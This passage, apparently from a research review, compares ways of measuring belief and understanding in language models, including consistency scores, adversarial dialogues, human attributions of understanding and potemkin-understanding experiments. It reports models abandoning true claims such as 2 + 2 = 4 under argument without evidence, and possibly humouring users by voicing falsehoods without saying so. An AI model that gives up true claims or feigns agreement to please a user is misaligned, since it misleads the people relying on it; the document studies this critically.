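|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| Long factual answers (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 |

C3 did better than self-consistency on every benchmark, though often only slightly. On SimpleQA, given random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, C3 would rank the correct one higher in about 82 of 100 pairs, and self-consistency in 79. On the statistics questions, neither was much better than chance. The comparison gives no confidence intervals, so the smallest differences may not mean much. Self-consistency did better on one of the other metrics, which measured how well a score identifies errors in long factual answers. Except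 on the statistics questions, both methods were far better than asking the models how confident they were, which gave an AUROC of roughly 0.5 on every benchmark.

The advantage is larger for calibration, which is how closely a score matches the rate of correct answers. On SimpleQA, the average gap was 0.166 for C3 and 0.393 for self-consistency. Models often repeat the same wrong answer to these questions, which makes self-consistency too high. The added sentence seems to change some of those answers.

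AUROC compares answers to different questions, so familiarity could explain much of this result too. A score that only separated easy questions from hard ones could get a high AUROC. Wu and colleagues would need to compare answers to equally difficult questions to show that C3 detects more than difficulty.

Correctness is also an awkward standard for a measure of belief. If a document-trained model confidently gives 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes whatever sentence comes first, C3 should be high, because the model's answer is firm. Checking C3 against correctness would count that high score as an error.

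### Arguing about basic facts

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) put models under far more pressure. They define a core belief as a commitment that many other beliefs depend on and that people normally keep even after losing an argument about it. They tested five candidates: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

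In their method, Adversarial Dialogue Trees, each conversation opens with a false statement, which the model rejects. The researchers then try to persuade it to abandon that position. They question whether something trained on text can know anything, appeal to friendship and trust, use the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticise how it argues, but they offer no evidence about the claim. A model counts as capitulating if it endorses the false statement or openly suspends judgement about the true one, but not if it admits some uncertainty while still affirming the truth.

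All eight models available in October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026, the researchers tried eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on the older models, but the researchers still got all eight to give in. The newer models tended to concede first that their confidence only reflected their training data, then accept that this applied to the claim in question, and eventually withdraw the claim.

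The main limitation is that the researchers counted a model as having capitulated on a proposition if it did so in any of five runs of the conversation. Their charts show up to 20 turns per conversation, which gives a model as many as 100 opportunities to capitulate. If a model had only a 2% chance of giving in at each turn, and the turns were independent, it would give in at least once in 100 turns about 87% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because the turns were not independent and the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. But it shows why the result is a poor guide to how often a model gives in, and the paper does not report those rates.

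The description of the procedure is also inconsistent. The methods section says the researchers stopped a conversation as soon as the model gave in, but the caption to the charts says every conversation ran for all 20 turns and models sometimes returned to the correct answer. A one-turn lapse seems less serious than a lasting change of position, and a person reading the conversation would probably judge them differently.

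### What the failures show

Sokol and colleagues are mostly careful in interpreting these failures. They take them as evidence against calling the five commitments core beliefs under the conditions they tested, but they do not infer that the models have no core beliefs or lack an internal model of the world. They also leave open whether the models defend these commitments more firmly than trivial ones. To settle that, they would need to put some minor facts through the same conversations. A model might defend 2 + 2 = 4 for ten turns and the location of a railroad for only two, and the current results could not show the difference.

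At one point in the discussion, the researchers go further and conclude that for current models it is "argument all the way down" and that resistance depended on the quality of the arguments. They did not measure argument quality separately, so this is more of an impression than a finding.

Sokol and colleagues didn't test people on the same dialogues, so the expectation that a person would hold firm comes from philosophy and psychological research on human beliefs. They acknowledge this, and predict that people given the same script would more often keep the belief while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument. That seems likely for arithmetic, but after 20 turns some people might say almost anything to end the conversation.

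A model might similarly say that the Earth is flat to go along with the user. The researchers excluded answers that the model presented as hypothetical, but they accept that it could be playing along without saying so. Slocum and colleagues created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm, and compared a document-trained model with one instructed to pretend. For the subtle falsehoods and the events dated before the training data ended, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often, while the document-trained model tended to stick to it. The same test at the end of an adversarial dialogue would help show whether the model had changed its position or was only humouring the user.

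### Arguing about policy

Opinions on policy have no agreed correct answer, so a change of mind is harder to interpret. In 2025, researchers working on political bias developed a measure of belief depth for such opinions, different from the one for implanted facts. They gave 12 models 19 statements on economic policy from the Political Compass, an online political quiz. One statement was that protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade. They recorded whether each model agreed, then presented the statement again with an argument for or against it written by another model. They called the model's opinion "true" if its position stayed the same and "pretending" if it changed.

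At first, they told left- and right-leaning models to answer as a left- or right-leaning person, and defined a model as pretending whenever the role conflicted with its usual politics. GPT-4o then tried to identify the pretending models from single answers. It correctly classified 89% of answers from left-leaning models in a left-leaning role, but only 12% of those from right-leaning models in the same role. It generally classified fluent left-wing answers as sincere, whichever model had written them. Two automatic measures based on the models' internal signals were also unreliable, and the better one was right only slightly more than half the time.

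The researchers concluded that a model's general politics was a poor guide to its opinion on a given topic, since a right-leaning model can favour a left-wing policy. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they still assigned the new label by definition, without evidence from outside the test that the opinions labelled true were genuine.

They then compared the labels with semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. To compute it, they sampled several answers to the same statement, grouped those with the same meaning, and estimated the probability $p_i$ of each group:

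$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and about 0.69 if they divide evenly between two meanings. The researchers expected higher entropy for opinions that the model later abandoned. The AUROC was above 0.6 for most models, and the highest was 0.78.

This result is circular as evidence that the method detects genuine belief. The researchers score the entropy against the labels, so a high AUROC cannot show that the labels are right. If "pretending" really meant being open to persuasion, entropy could predict it just as well. The association is still informative, because the entropy and the labels come from different sets of answers. It shows that opinions that vary between samples are also easier to change with an argument. The paper's introduction describes the 0.78 as comparable to human expert assessments, but the methods and results contain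 none, so the figure should not count as validation against people.

The headline consistency figures, which run from 58% to 95% for the left-leaning models, are also easy to misread as the share of opinions that survived an argument. The researchers tested each topic in three conditions, with the model playing no role, a left-leaning person or a right-leaning person. They counted a topic as consistent if the model held a stable opinion on one side in at least one condition and never held a stable opinion on the other side. With no role to play, the left-leaning models changed about 52% of their opinions after an argument, and the right-leaning models changed 42%. A person who changed their mind about tariffs after hearing a good argument might seem thoughtful, but under this measure their original opinion would count as a pretence.

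### Comparing the measures

The table sets these measures beside NCB.

| Measure | Assumption about belief | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| NCB | A model that believes a fact also answers questions about related facts correctly | Accuracy lost in stress tests |
| Belief depth, implanted facts | A model applies a believed claim widely, defends it and represents it like a true statement | The original model, other ways of implanting the claim, and known truths |
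| C3 | Irrelevant context does not change the answers | Whether the answers are correct |
| Adversarial Dialogue Trees | A core belief survives pressure that brings no evidence against it | Expectations from research on human beliefs, with no matched human test |
| Belief depth, policy opinions | A genuine opinion does not change after an argument | Semantic entropy, scored against the measure's own labels |

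The papers that introduced the four measures in this section do not compare them on the same facts. Wu and colleagues come closest, but they compared their measure with self-consistency, consistency across paraphrases, self-reported confidence and a fact-checking tool. C3 and NCB would be fairly easy to compare, because both research groups used questions from versions of SimpleQA.

The measures' definitions guarantee that they will sometimes disagree. A document-trained model that always answers 450°F, uses that temperature in its recipes and defends it against objections would score highly on belief depth. Its C3 would be close to 1 if an irrelevant sentence didn't change its answers. But its NCB would be 0, because 450°F is the wrong answer to the target question.

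## What people judge when they judge understanding

The researchers who designed these measures did not check them against human judges. To add that comparison, one would first need to know what people respond to when they say someone understands something. Philosophers have proposed several answers, and psychologists have tested some of them on ordinary people. Most of this work concerns judgements about other people. Experiments on language models have mainly measured how far people trust a model's answers or what kind of mind they think it has. None from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well people think a model understands a particular fact.

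### Knowing why and understanding why

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines that his house has burned down because of faulty wiring, and that he tells his young son the cause. The boy can now fairly say that he knows why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that the boy understands why it happened. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015) discuss this case in *Depth and deference* and call what the boy lacks explanatory depth.

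Other philosophers describe what the boy lacks as a grasp of connections. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) summarise several such accounts in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Jonathan Kvanvig takes understanding to be a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm takes it to be the ability to see how the parts of something fit together. Beckmann and Queloz start from the same idea and add that the most important connections are often causes or unifying laws.

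NCB measures part of this, because it checks whether a model also gets related facts right. But few of its neighbour questions seem to require an explanation. Someone could know Newton's birthplace, profession and dates without understanding how any of them explains anything else.

Many of these accounts also require the connections to be true, just as NCB requires the answers to be true. Catherine Elgin argues for a looser condition, because scientists often understand things through idealisations. A student who uses the ideal gas law to predict what a heated balloon will do seems to understand something about gases, although no real gas obeys the law exactly. Judges who share Elgin's view would probably be more generous to a model that gives a simplified explanation.

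The wording of the question also matters. The study by Wilkenfeld and colleagues covered only understanding why something is so. In *Folk Attributions of Understanding* (2016), the same three researchers also compared judgements that someone "knows that" something is so with judgements that someone "understands that" it is so, and found no significant difference. Many of NCB's target questions ask for a bare fact, such as the city where a railroad originated. Judges asked whether a model understands that the railroad began in Belfast might just report whether it knows this.

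### Abilities a judge could look for

Judges need something more concrete to look for than a grasp of connections, and Alison Hills's account of understanding why gives them a set of abilities. On her view, someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also reason correctly from cause to result and back, both in the original case and in similar ones. A judge could therefore ask for an explanation, a consequence and a verdict on a changed case.

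The table applies this to the fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The last column shows how a model could answer correctly without the ability.

| Ability | Question | Another source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Why does the water boil at a lower temperature? | A memorised textbook sentence about air pressure |
| Drawing a consequence | Does pasta need longer to cook there? | Common cooking advice |
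| Handling a changed case | What if the mountain hut is sealed and kept at sea-level pressure? | A similar puzzle in the training text |

The changed case is probably the most informative of these, because fewer texts discuss sealed mountain huts than cooking times. But it is informative only to the extent that it is unfamiliar to the model, which is hard to judge because the model has read far more than the person asking. A single question is also less informative about a model than about a person because, as Queloz and Beckmann warned, a model may have some of these abilities without the others.

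"Changed case" can also mean either a new question about the same situation or a change in the situation itself. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Yiling Wu, 2026) describes two systems that have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every question about which places connect and which route is shortest. Both then receive complete reports about a different set of passages between six places with the same names. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. More questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference.

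In the boiling example, the sealed hut question only requires the model to apply an explanation it already has. Working out an unfamiliar law from observations is a different capacity. Questions like the sealed hut one seem better for rating whether a model understands a given fact, since people can understand why water boils without being able to discover the reason themselves. Judges may not make this distinction unless asked to, and some could give a model a lower rating because they think it cannot learn.

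### How people attribute understanding to other people

Philosophers' verdicts on cases like the house fire do not always match those of other people. Wilkenfeld and colleagues ran four experiments to find out whether ordinary speakers demand more depth for understanding than for knowledge. In the first, online participants read about a man called Richard. In one version, Richard had learned a few true things about Mercury and about general relativity. Someone had told him that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit, but he could not answer any follow-up questions. In the other version, he knew a lot about both subjects but had never made the connection. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, either whether Richard "knows why" the orbit has these oddities or whether he "understands why".

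People credited Richard with very little knowledge or understanding when he had not made the connection, and with significantly more of both when he had heard the explanation. Hearing it raised his perceived knowledge more than his perceived understanding. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010) but modest.

The experiment was fairly small. The researchers kept 142 participants, but some read a third version that this analysis excludes. The reported statistics imply that about 92 people remained, or roughly 23 in each of the four groups. Another 188 had dropped out, withheld consent or failed a comprehension question. The results therefore describe people who read short texts carefully, who may be the right population for a rating study but don't represent the general public.

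Both versions of Richard are relevant to NCB. The well-informed one knew many facts about Mercury, including its mass, volume and distance from the sun, but this did almost nothing to persuade people that he understood the orbit. The one who had heard the explanation could answer the target question and several simple questions about related facts, so he might score highly on a test built like NCB. People were less willing to credit him with understanding than with knowledge, because he had nothing further to say about the explanation itself.

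Wilkenfeld and colleagues also found that the more understanding people attributed to someone, the more willing they were to defer to that person as an expert. They argue that attributions of understanding serve partly to guide this deference. Someone with a deep explanation can probably answer a wider range of questions about the subject, so it is useful to have a word that identifies such people. The correlation fits this account, but it would also appear if both judgements reflected how competent the person seemed.

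Judges may also care how a belief came about. Someone who reads the time from a stopped watch when it happens to be right has a true belief by luck, and most philosophers deny that this is knowledge. Kvanvig imagines a reader who can answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. She learned this from a correct history book, but could easily have picked up one of many mistaken ones. Kvanvig says she understands the subject, though her beliefs may be too lucky to count as knowledge.

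Grimm disagrees and offers his own case. In it, Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer touch a chestnut, which shatters, and she correctly concludes that the blow broke it. Usually, however, the blacksmith heats the anvil and times his hammer to touch the chestnut just as the heat makes it explode, so on a normal day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm denies that she understands why the chestnut shattered.

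Wilkenfeld and colleagues tested cases like these on ordinary people and found that neither philosopher was entirely right. Luck only weakly affected whether participants attributed understanding, as Kvanvig would expect, but it affected attributions of knowledge no more strongly, which fits Grimm's view that the two go together. Participants' judgements changed mainly when the belief had no proper causal link to the fact that made it true. A model that copies "Belfast" out of the question is arguably in that position, since it would give the same answer whatever the geography of Maine. Judges might withhold credit if they noticed the copying, but a correct answer would not reveal it.

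Moral considerations can affect the judgement too. In what psychologists call the side-effect effect, people describe an action differently depending on whether its side effect was good or bad. For example, they tend to say that a manager harmed the environment intentionally, but not that he helped it intentionally, even if he was equally indifferent in both cases. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found this effect in attributions of understanding as well. Ratings of a model's understanding might therefore depend partly on whether the facts concern something harmful.

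People also misjudge their own understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, had them write step-by-step explanations, and then asked again. The second ratings were lower because trying to explain had exposed gaps. People overestimated their understanding of how things work much more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories. A judge who overestimates how well they understand a toilet may therefore not notice that a model's explanation has left out a step.

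### What shifts judgements of language models

The most detailed evidence on how people judge a model's answers comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024). Its 301 participants, all in the United States, each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

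People were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With the models' ordinary explanations, a correct answer got a higher rating than an incorrect one in 59% or 60% of pairs, when guessing would give about 50%. The models' own confidence was higher for the correct answer in 75% to 78% of pairs. The gap may be slightly exaggerated, because the printed formula counts a tie as a failure, and people who answer in round numbers produce more ties than a computed probability does.

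Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, particularly on the exam questions. This is partly because the researchers selected questions so that low and high model confidence were about equally common, which left the models with only 50% to 63% of the answers correct. Someone who expected a model's usual performance would have guessed too high. The selection of questions cannot explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

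In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Each began with a phrase indicating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came in a long version, a short version or a bare statement of the answer with no reasons. The median length was 115 words for GPT-3.5's long versions, 34 for its short ones and 9 for the bare statements from all the models. People responded strongly to the stated certainty. They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and in short ones than in bare statements, but the added text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The corresponding figure was 54% for long explanations and 57% for bare statements, and the researchers found moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

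This effect could distort a comparison with NCB. If a model writes more about famous subjects than obscure ones, its longer answers will raise the ratings of the same facts that tend to get high NCB scores. The ratings and scores would then agree to some extent even if judges responded only to length.

Recruiting people who consider themselves knowledgeable might not help much. On the GPT-3.5 questions, participants who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% did not do clearly better than the rest (60.0% against 57.9%). But few of them were real experts. When they chose their own answers after seeing the model's, they usually picked the same option and were right about as often as the model. Real experts, such as an astronomer rating an explanation of Mercury's orbit, could well do better.

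The study measured confidence that an answer is correct, which is only part of what people look for in understanding. A judge could be sure that a model is right and still suspect that it is reciting. The models are also old by the standards of 2026, and the effects may not be the same size for current ones. But judges who cannot assess an answer's content go by how thorough it looks, and this explanation for the influence of length does not depend on the model.

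People's judgements also depend on what they have heard about language models in general. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos shared most of their content, but one presented language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

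Those who had seen the companion video attributed more of these capacities to the models than the other groups. The machine and tool videos changed how people felt about the models and how much they trusted them, but not which capacities they attributed to them. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 participants. In that study, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Judges who had just seen it might therefore take the contradiction about Belfast more seriously than judges who had seen no video.

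One of the 40 capacities was understanding how others are feeling, which is very different from understanding why water boils. The study shows that a few minutes of framing can shift judgements about a model's mind, but framing could affect ratings of a specific explanation less, because the judge would have an answer to examine.

Judges also differ in how much they have used these systems. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey by Colombatto and Fleming found that most people in a representative American sample attributed some degree of experience to ChatGPT, and that frequent users did so more. Using ChatGPT may change how people see it, or people who already see it this way may use it more. *Six misconceptions about large language models* cites nationally representative research which found that people have come to see AI as more human-like over time. If ratings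 of understanding follow the same trend, the same answers could get higher ratings in 2028 than in 2026.

### Whether ordinary judgement fixes the standard

One argument that human judgement is good enough to serve as the standard for a metric is that "understanding" is an ordinary word, which means what competent speakers use it to mean. If well-informed people agree that the boy does not understand why his house burned down, it is hard to see what discovery could show that they are all wrong. Philosophers rely on such judgements too. Kvanvig and Grimm appeal to what seems true in particular cases, and Wilkenfeld and colleagues point out that any attempt to refine a concept must start with the one people already have.

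Individual judgements can be wrong. If a judge rates an explanation higher because it is longer, that is a mistake by the judge's own standards, since few people would defend length as a sign of understanding. The standard is therefore, at most, what people would say after seeing enough evidence and ignoring features they consider irrelevant.

A more troubling objection is that people's judgements are anthropocentric, because they learned to use the word "understand" about other human beings. A judge may deny that a model understands arithmetic because it fails at a sum any child could do, or because it reaches the right answer by an unfamiliar route. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the total at around 92, others work out the last digit, and together they produce 95. Some people would say that this is not really addition, although the part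 that handles the last digit resembles what children learn to do when they carry. The bias can also favour the model, when a judge takes fluent prose as a sign of a mind like their own. *Six misconceptions* counts both reactions as errors.

Defenders of ordinary judgement can answer that better-informed judges would correct their biases, so bias is a reason to improve the standard rather than replace it. This answer works well for fluency and length. It is less convincing for unfamiliar mechanisms, because two people could know exactly how Claude 3.5 adds and still disagree about whether understanding requires a more human method. In such cases the ordinary concept of understanding may not determine who is right, and an experiment could only measure how many people hold each view.

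The link with deference partly solves this problem. If people attribute understanding in order to identify whom to consult, an attribution fails its purpose when the supposed expert later gets related questions wrong. Judges can then be wrong about a model even if they all agree, and asking the model further questions can reveal their mistake.

### Whether internal mechanisms should decide

Beckmann and Queloz look inside the model instead. One of their main examples is a small network that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, in which 55 + 71 comes to 13 because the count returns to 0 after 112. At first the network memorised the sums it had seen and failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the new sums right. Researchers who examined its parameters found that it represented the numbers as rotations around a circle and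 added the angles. Beckmann and Queloz regard this as a form of understanding, because one principle had replaced a long list of separate facts.

They argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal such a principle in a large model, because many shallow mechanisms together could also produce broad success. The argument would apply even to a perfectly unbiased judge, since it concerns what answers can show.

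Internal evidence is informative, but someone still has to judge whether it shows understanding. Beckmann and Queloz use the word "understanding" because the circle method meets conditions from the philosophical literature, and philosophers often test those conditions against verdicts on cases like the house fire. Behaviour also matters more in this example than the argument suggests, because the jump in accuracy on new sums was the first sign that something had changed.

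There are also practical obstacles. The clearest results come from small networks trained on one narrow task. Researchers can now trace some of the mechanisms behind particular answers in much larger models, but doing this for thousands of facts would be a lot of work. Finding a good mechanism also does not show that it produced the answer. In one line of research, a circuit that correctly handled the logical form of an argument was sometimes outweighed by mechanisms that responded to its content, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Simpler internal tests can mislead too. The probes used by Slocum and colleagues classified as true claims that the model soon dropped.

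### Prediction and the lookup table

Daniel Dennett's work suggests a standard that can be applied without a panel of judges or knowledge of a system's internal workings. We can predict what a system will do from its physical parts or its design, but it is often easier to treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. He held that if this approach reliably predicts a system's behaviour across many situations, the system really has those beliefs, and there is no deeper fact to look for.

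Applied to understanding, this idea would mean that a model understands why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain if assuming that it does correctly predicts its answers about pasta, sealed huts and whatever else people ask. A judge's opinion would then be a prediction that the model's answers to further questions could confirm or refute.

In 1981, Ned Block described an imaginary machine to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. Its programmers have made a table of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. An observer could predict its behaviour as well as an intelligent speaker's. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking.

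A common reply is that such a machine could never exist. If there were only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, a 20-turn conversation could go in 10<sup>60</sup> ways, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Any real system that did well in long, open conversations would have to use something more compact than a table of replies. Dennett can therefore accept that the imaginary machine understands nothing and still trust his test for anything that could be built. But the size of the table does not affect Block's point, which was about what understanding is.

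The reply also depends on the conversation being open-ended. NCB has fewer than 18,000 target and neighbour questions in all, so a program could look up every answer in a table that fits easily on a phone and get a perfect NCB score on every fact. Someone who read only those answers might well credit the program with understanding, but they would discover their mistake as soon as they asked about something that was not in the table.

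## Why robustness and understanding can come apart

The lookup program shows that a high NCB score doesn't have to come from understanding. Real language models are not lookup tables, but things other than understanding could also affect their scores. How much this matters depends on what makes a measure valid, and psychologists have given two quite different accounts of that.

### Two accounts of validity

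In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed using a theory of the trait to validate a test of something like anxiety, which has no agreed direct measurement to compare the test with. If the theory predicts that anxious people sleep badly, avoid risks and calm down after taking a sedative, then scores on a good anxiety test should be related to all of these. They called such a set of expected relations a nomological network. The more of these relations researchers find, the better their grounds for interpreting the score as a measure of anxiety.

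Signs of understanding would presumably include explaining a fact, applying it to changed cases and getting high ratings from well-informed judges. NCB's stress tests examine only one possible sign, resistance to misleading context.

But a score can fit a network for the wrong reason. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability, vocabulary and skill at arithmetic, because older children have bigger feet. In 2004, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued for a stricter condition, that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Teaching a child to read does not make the child's feet grow, so by this standard shoe size does not measure reading ability, even though it predicts it.

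This condition is hard to apply to language models. It requires understanding to be a real property that a model can have more or less of, and Queloz and Beckmann's account of many parallel mechanisms makes that uncertain. Cronbach and Meehl's approach is more practical, because a researcher can look for the expected relations without settling what understanding is. But the causal account is better at exposing misleading agreement between a metric and human judgement. If familiarity with a fact raises both the NCB score and the judges' ratings, the two will agree even if understanding affects neither.

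Familiarity is therefore one rival cause. There are at least four others, and each would leave a different pattern in the data.

### Questions designed for people

A teacher can use a few questions to test whether a student understands a concept, because people tend to misunderstand things in predictable ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) states this idea formally and argues that it may not hold for language models.

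They start with the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all pieces of text relevant to a concept. For the haiku, this would include possible definitions as well as poems that might or might not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). There is one correct interpretation, $f^*$, and a set $\mathcal{F}_h$ of all the interpretations that a human might have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of examples for which the following holds:

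$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

A person who gets every example in $S$ right must have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every example in $S$ right but has a wrong interpretation. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements.

As a simplified example, suppose the only mistake people make about haikus is thinking that the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven.

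| Interpretation | "The lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Confused person | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Model with potemkin understanding | Valid | Invalid | Valid |

The definition alone separates the confused person from someone who understands, so it is a keystone set for people. The model gives the right definition but judges poems wrongly, so the definition alone can't be used to distinguish it from someone who understands.

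Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because the test would still work if models made only some of the mistakes people make and no others.

NCB similarly assumes that a model that has memorised the target fact without the surrounding structure will get some neighbour questions wrong. The questions are meant to identify such models, and they can't do so if the models answer them all correctly.

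### What the potemkin experiments found

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all date from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers used definitions as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then measured the potemkin rate, which is how often a model fails to use a concept it has defined correctly. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised the mistake.

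| Task | What the model had to do | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating | Write an example that also meets other conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 | 40% |

Of the three rates, only the classification rate is doubled, so that 1 corresponds to guessing between yes and no. This makes classification look like the hardest task in the third column, although the models made the fewest mistakes on it.

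These are high error rates for concepts that the models could define. But the researchers did not give the same tasks to people. They only gave examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. People memorise definitions too, and plenty of literature students could probably define anacoluthon, one of the concepts tested, as a sudden break in the grammar of a sentence and then miss it in a poem. The experiment shows that a model's definition of a concept is a poor guide to whether the model can use it, but not that a person's definition is a better guide.

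Some of the errors may also have little to do with the concepts. In the literary generation task, the prompt could require a theme, a particular word and a rule such as avoiding all pronouns. A model that wrote a good paradox but included a pronoun might have counted as failing. For the psychological biases, models classified 40 posts from a Reddit forum, and the majority view of three experts was the correct answer. A model could reasonably disagree with the majority about whether a stranger's post shows naive cynicism.

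A single definition may be too small a keystone set, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated larger sets, which also required correct answers to several classification questions. They found only modest gains. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then got ten more questions right. A model with a 95% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would do this only about 60% of the time, so the larger sets could have been more informative than the modest gains suggest.

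The researchers also tested whether each model gave consistent answers. They asked it to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate prompt whether the text was an example. The two responses conflicted in about 11% of cases overall, but in 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. In another test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote new, related questions, answered them and graded their own answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time.

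The two tests give different results about which models are incoherent. Of the nine models tested, Claude 3.5 did second worst on the first test and best on the second, while Gemini 2.0 was among the best on the first and worst on the second. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, this is a reason to doubt that both tests measure the same failing. The difference may be partly because the second test also asked models to write a slightly wrong answer and grade it. If a model accidentally wrote a right answer and then graded it as correct, its score would get worse.

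Incoherence is also a problem for the formal argument, which assigns each model a single function $f$ that classifies every piece of text as valid or invalid. If a model generates a poem as an example of a haiku and then classifies the same poem as not a haiku, $f$ has no single value for that poem.

### Newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to use the rule in five other ways: write it as a program, recognise pairs that follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result to a possible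 starting grid.

On 400 public puzzles, the five models produced the right grid between 63% and 89% of the time, but they succeeded at all five other uses on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. They did so on 1% to 8% of the 50 puzzles the researchers wrote. The broader test also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the standard task but succeeded at all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

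The researchers point out that part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 85% chance of succeeding at each use would succeed at all five only 44% of the time. To make a fairer comparison, they retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. They found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials when they tried five different uses once each, and in 20.2% when they tried the same use five times. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points. But without the task of inventing a new pair, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%, so there is little evidence here that varying the questions exposes many more failures than repeating them.

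When a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle but got another use of the rule wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21.1% of the time. The researchers call this a "Potemkin-like failure mode" because the model has stated a rule correctly and then contradicted it. The low figure is largely a result of how these cases were selected. A wrong answer cannot agree with a program that captures the rule exactly, so agreement is possible only where the program has a flaw that the basic checks missed. The result does show that most of the errors did not come from consistently applying a slightly different rule.

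Beger and colleagues tested each use of the rule in a separate conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time and may sometimes have failed to find it. They also ran most of the models with little reasoning effort. Inconsistent answers therefore don't show that the model had worked out the rule in a given conversation and then failed to use it. A person who had forgotten the earlier attempts might be inconsistent in the same way, but the researchers didn't formally test people.

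Newer models still fail on related uses of a rule that they can state correctly. The whole argument depends on models failing this way more often than people, and whether they do is unknown. A researcher could test this by giving people and models the same neighbour questions, then the same tasks that require them to apply the answer. If the neighbour questions measure understanding in people but not in models, models will fail the later tasks more often than people with equally high neighbour scores, and judges who read only the neighbour answers will overrate the models.

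### Facts with little to understand

Neither of these experiments tested the kind of item that NCB uses. Mancoridis and colleagues explicitly exclude isolated facts, such as Abraham Lincoln being born in 1809, because they don't count as concepts without a general rule. Someone who understands what a haiku is can judge poems they have never seen, but knowing when Lincoln was born doesn't help them judge new cases in the same way.

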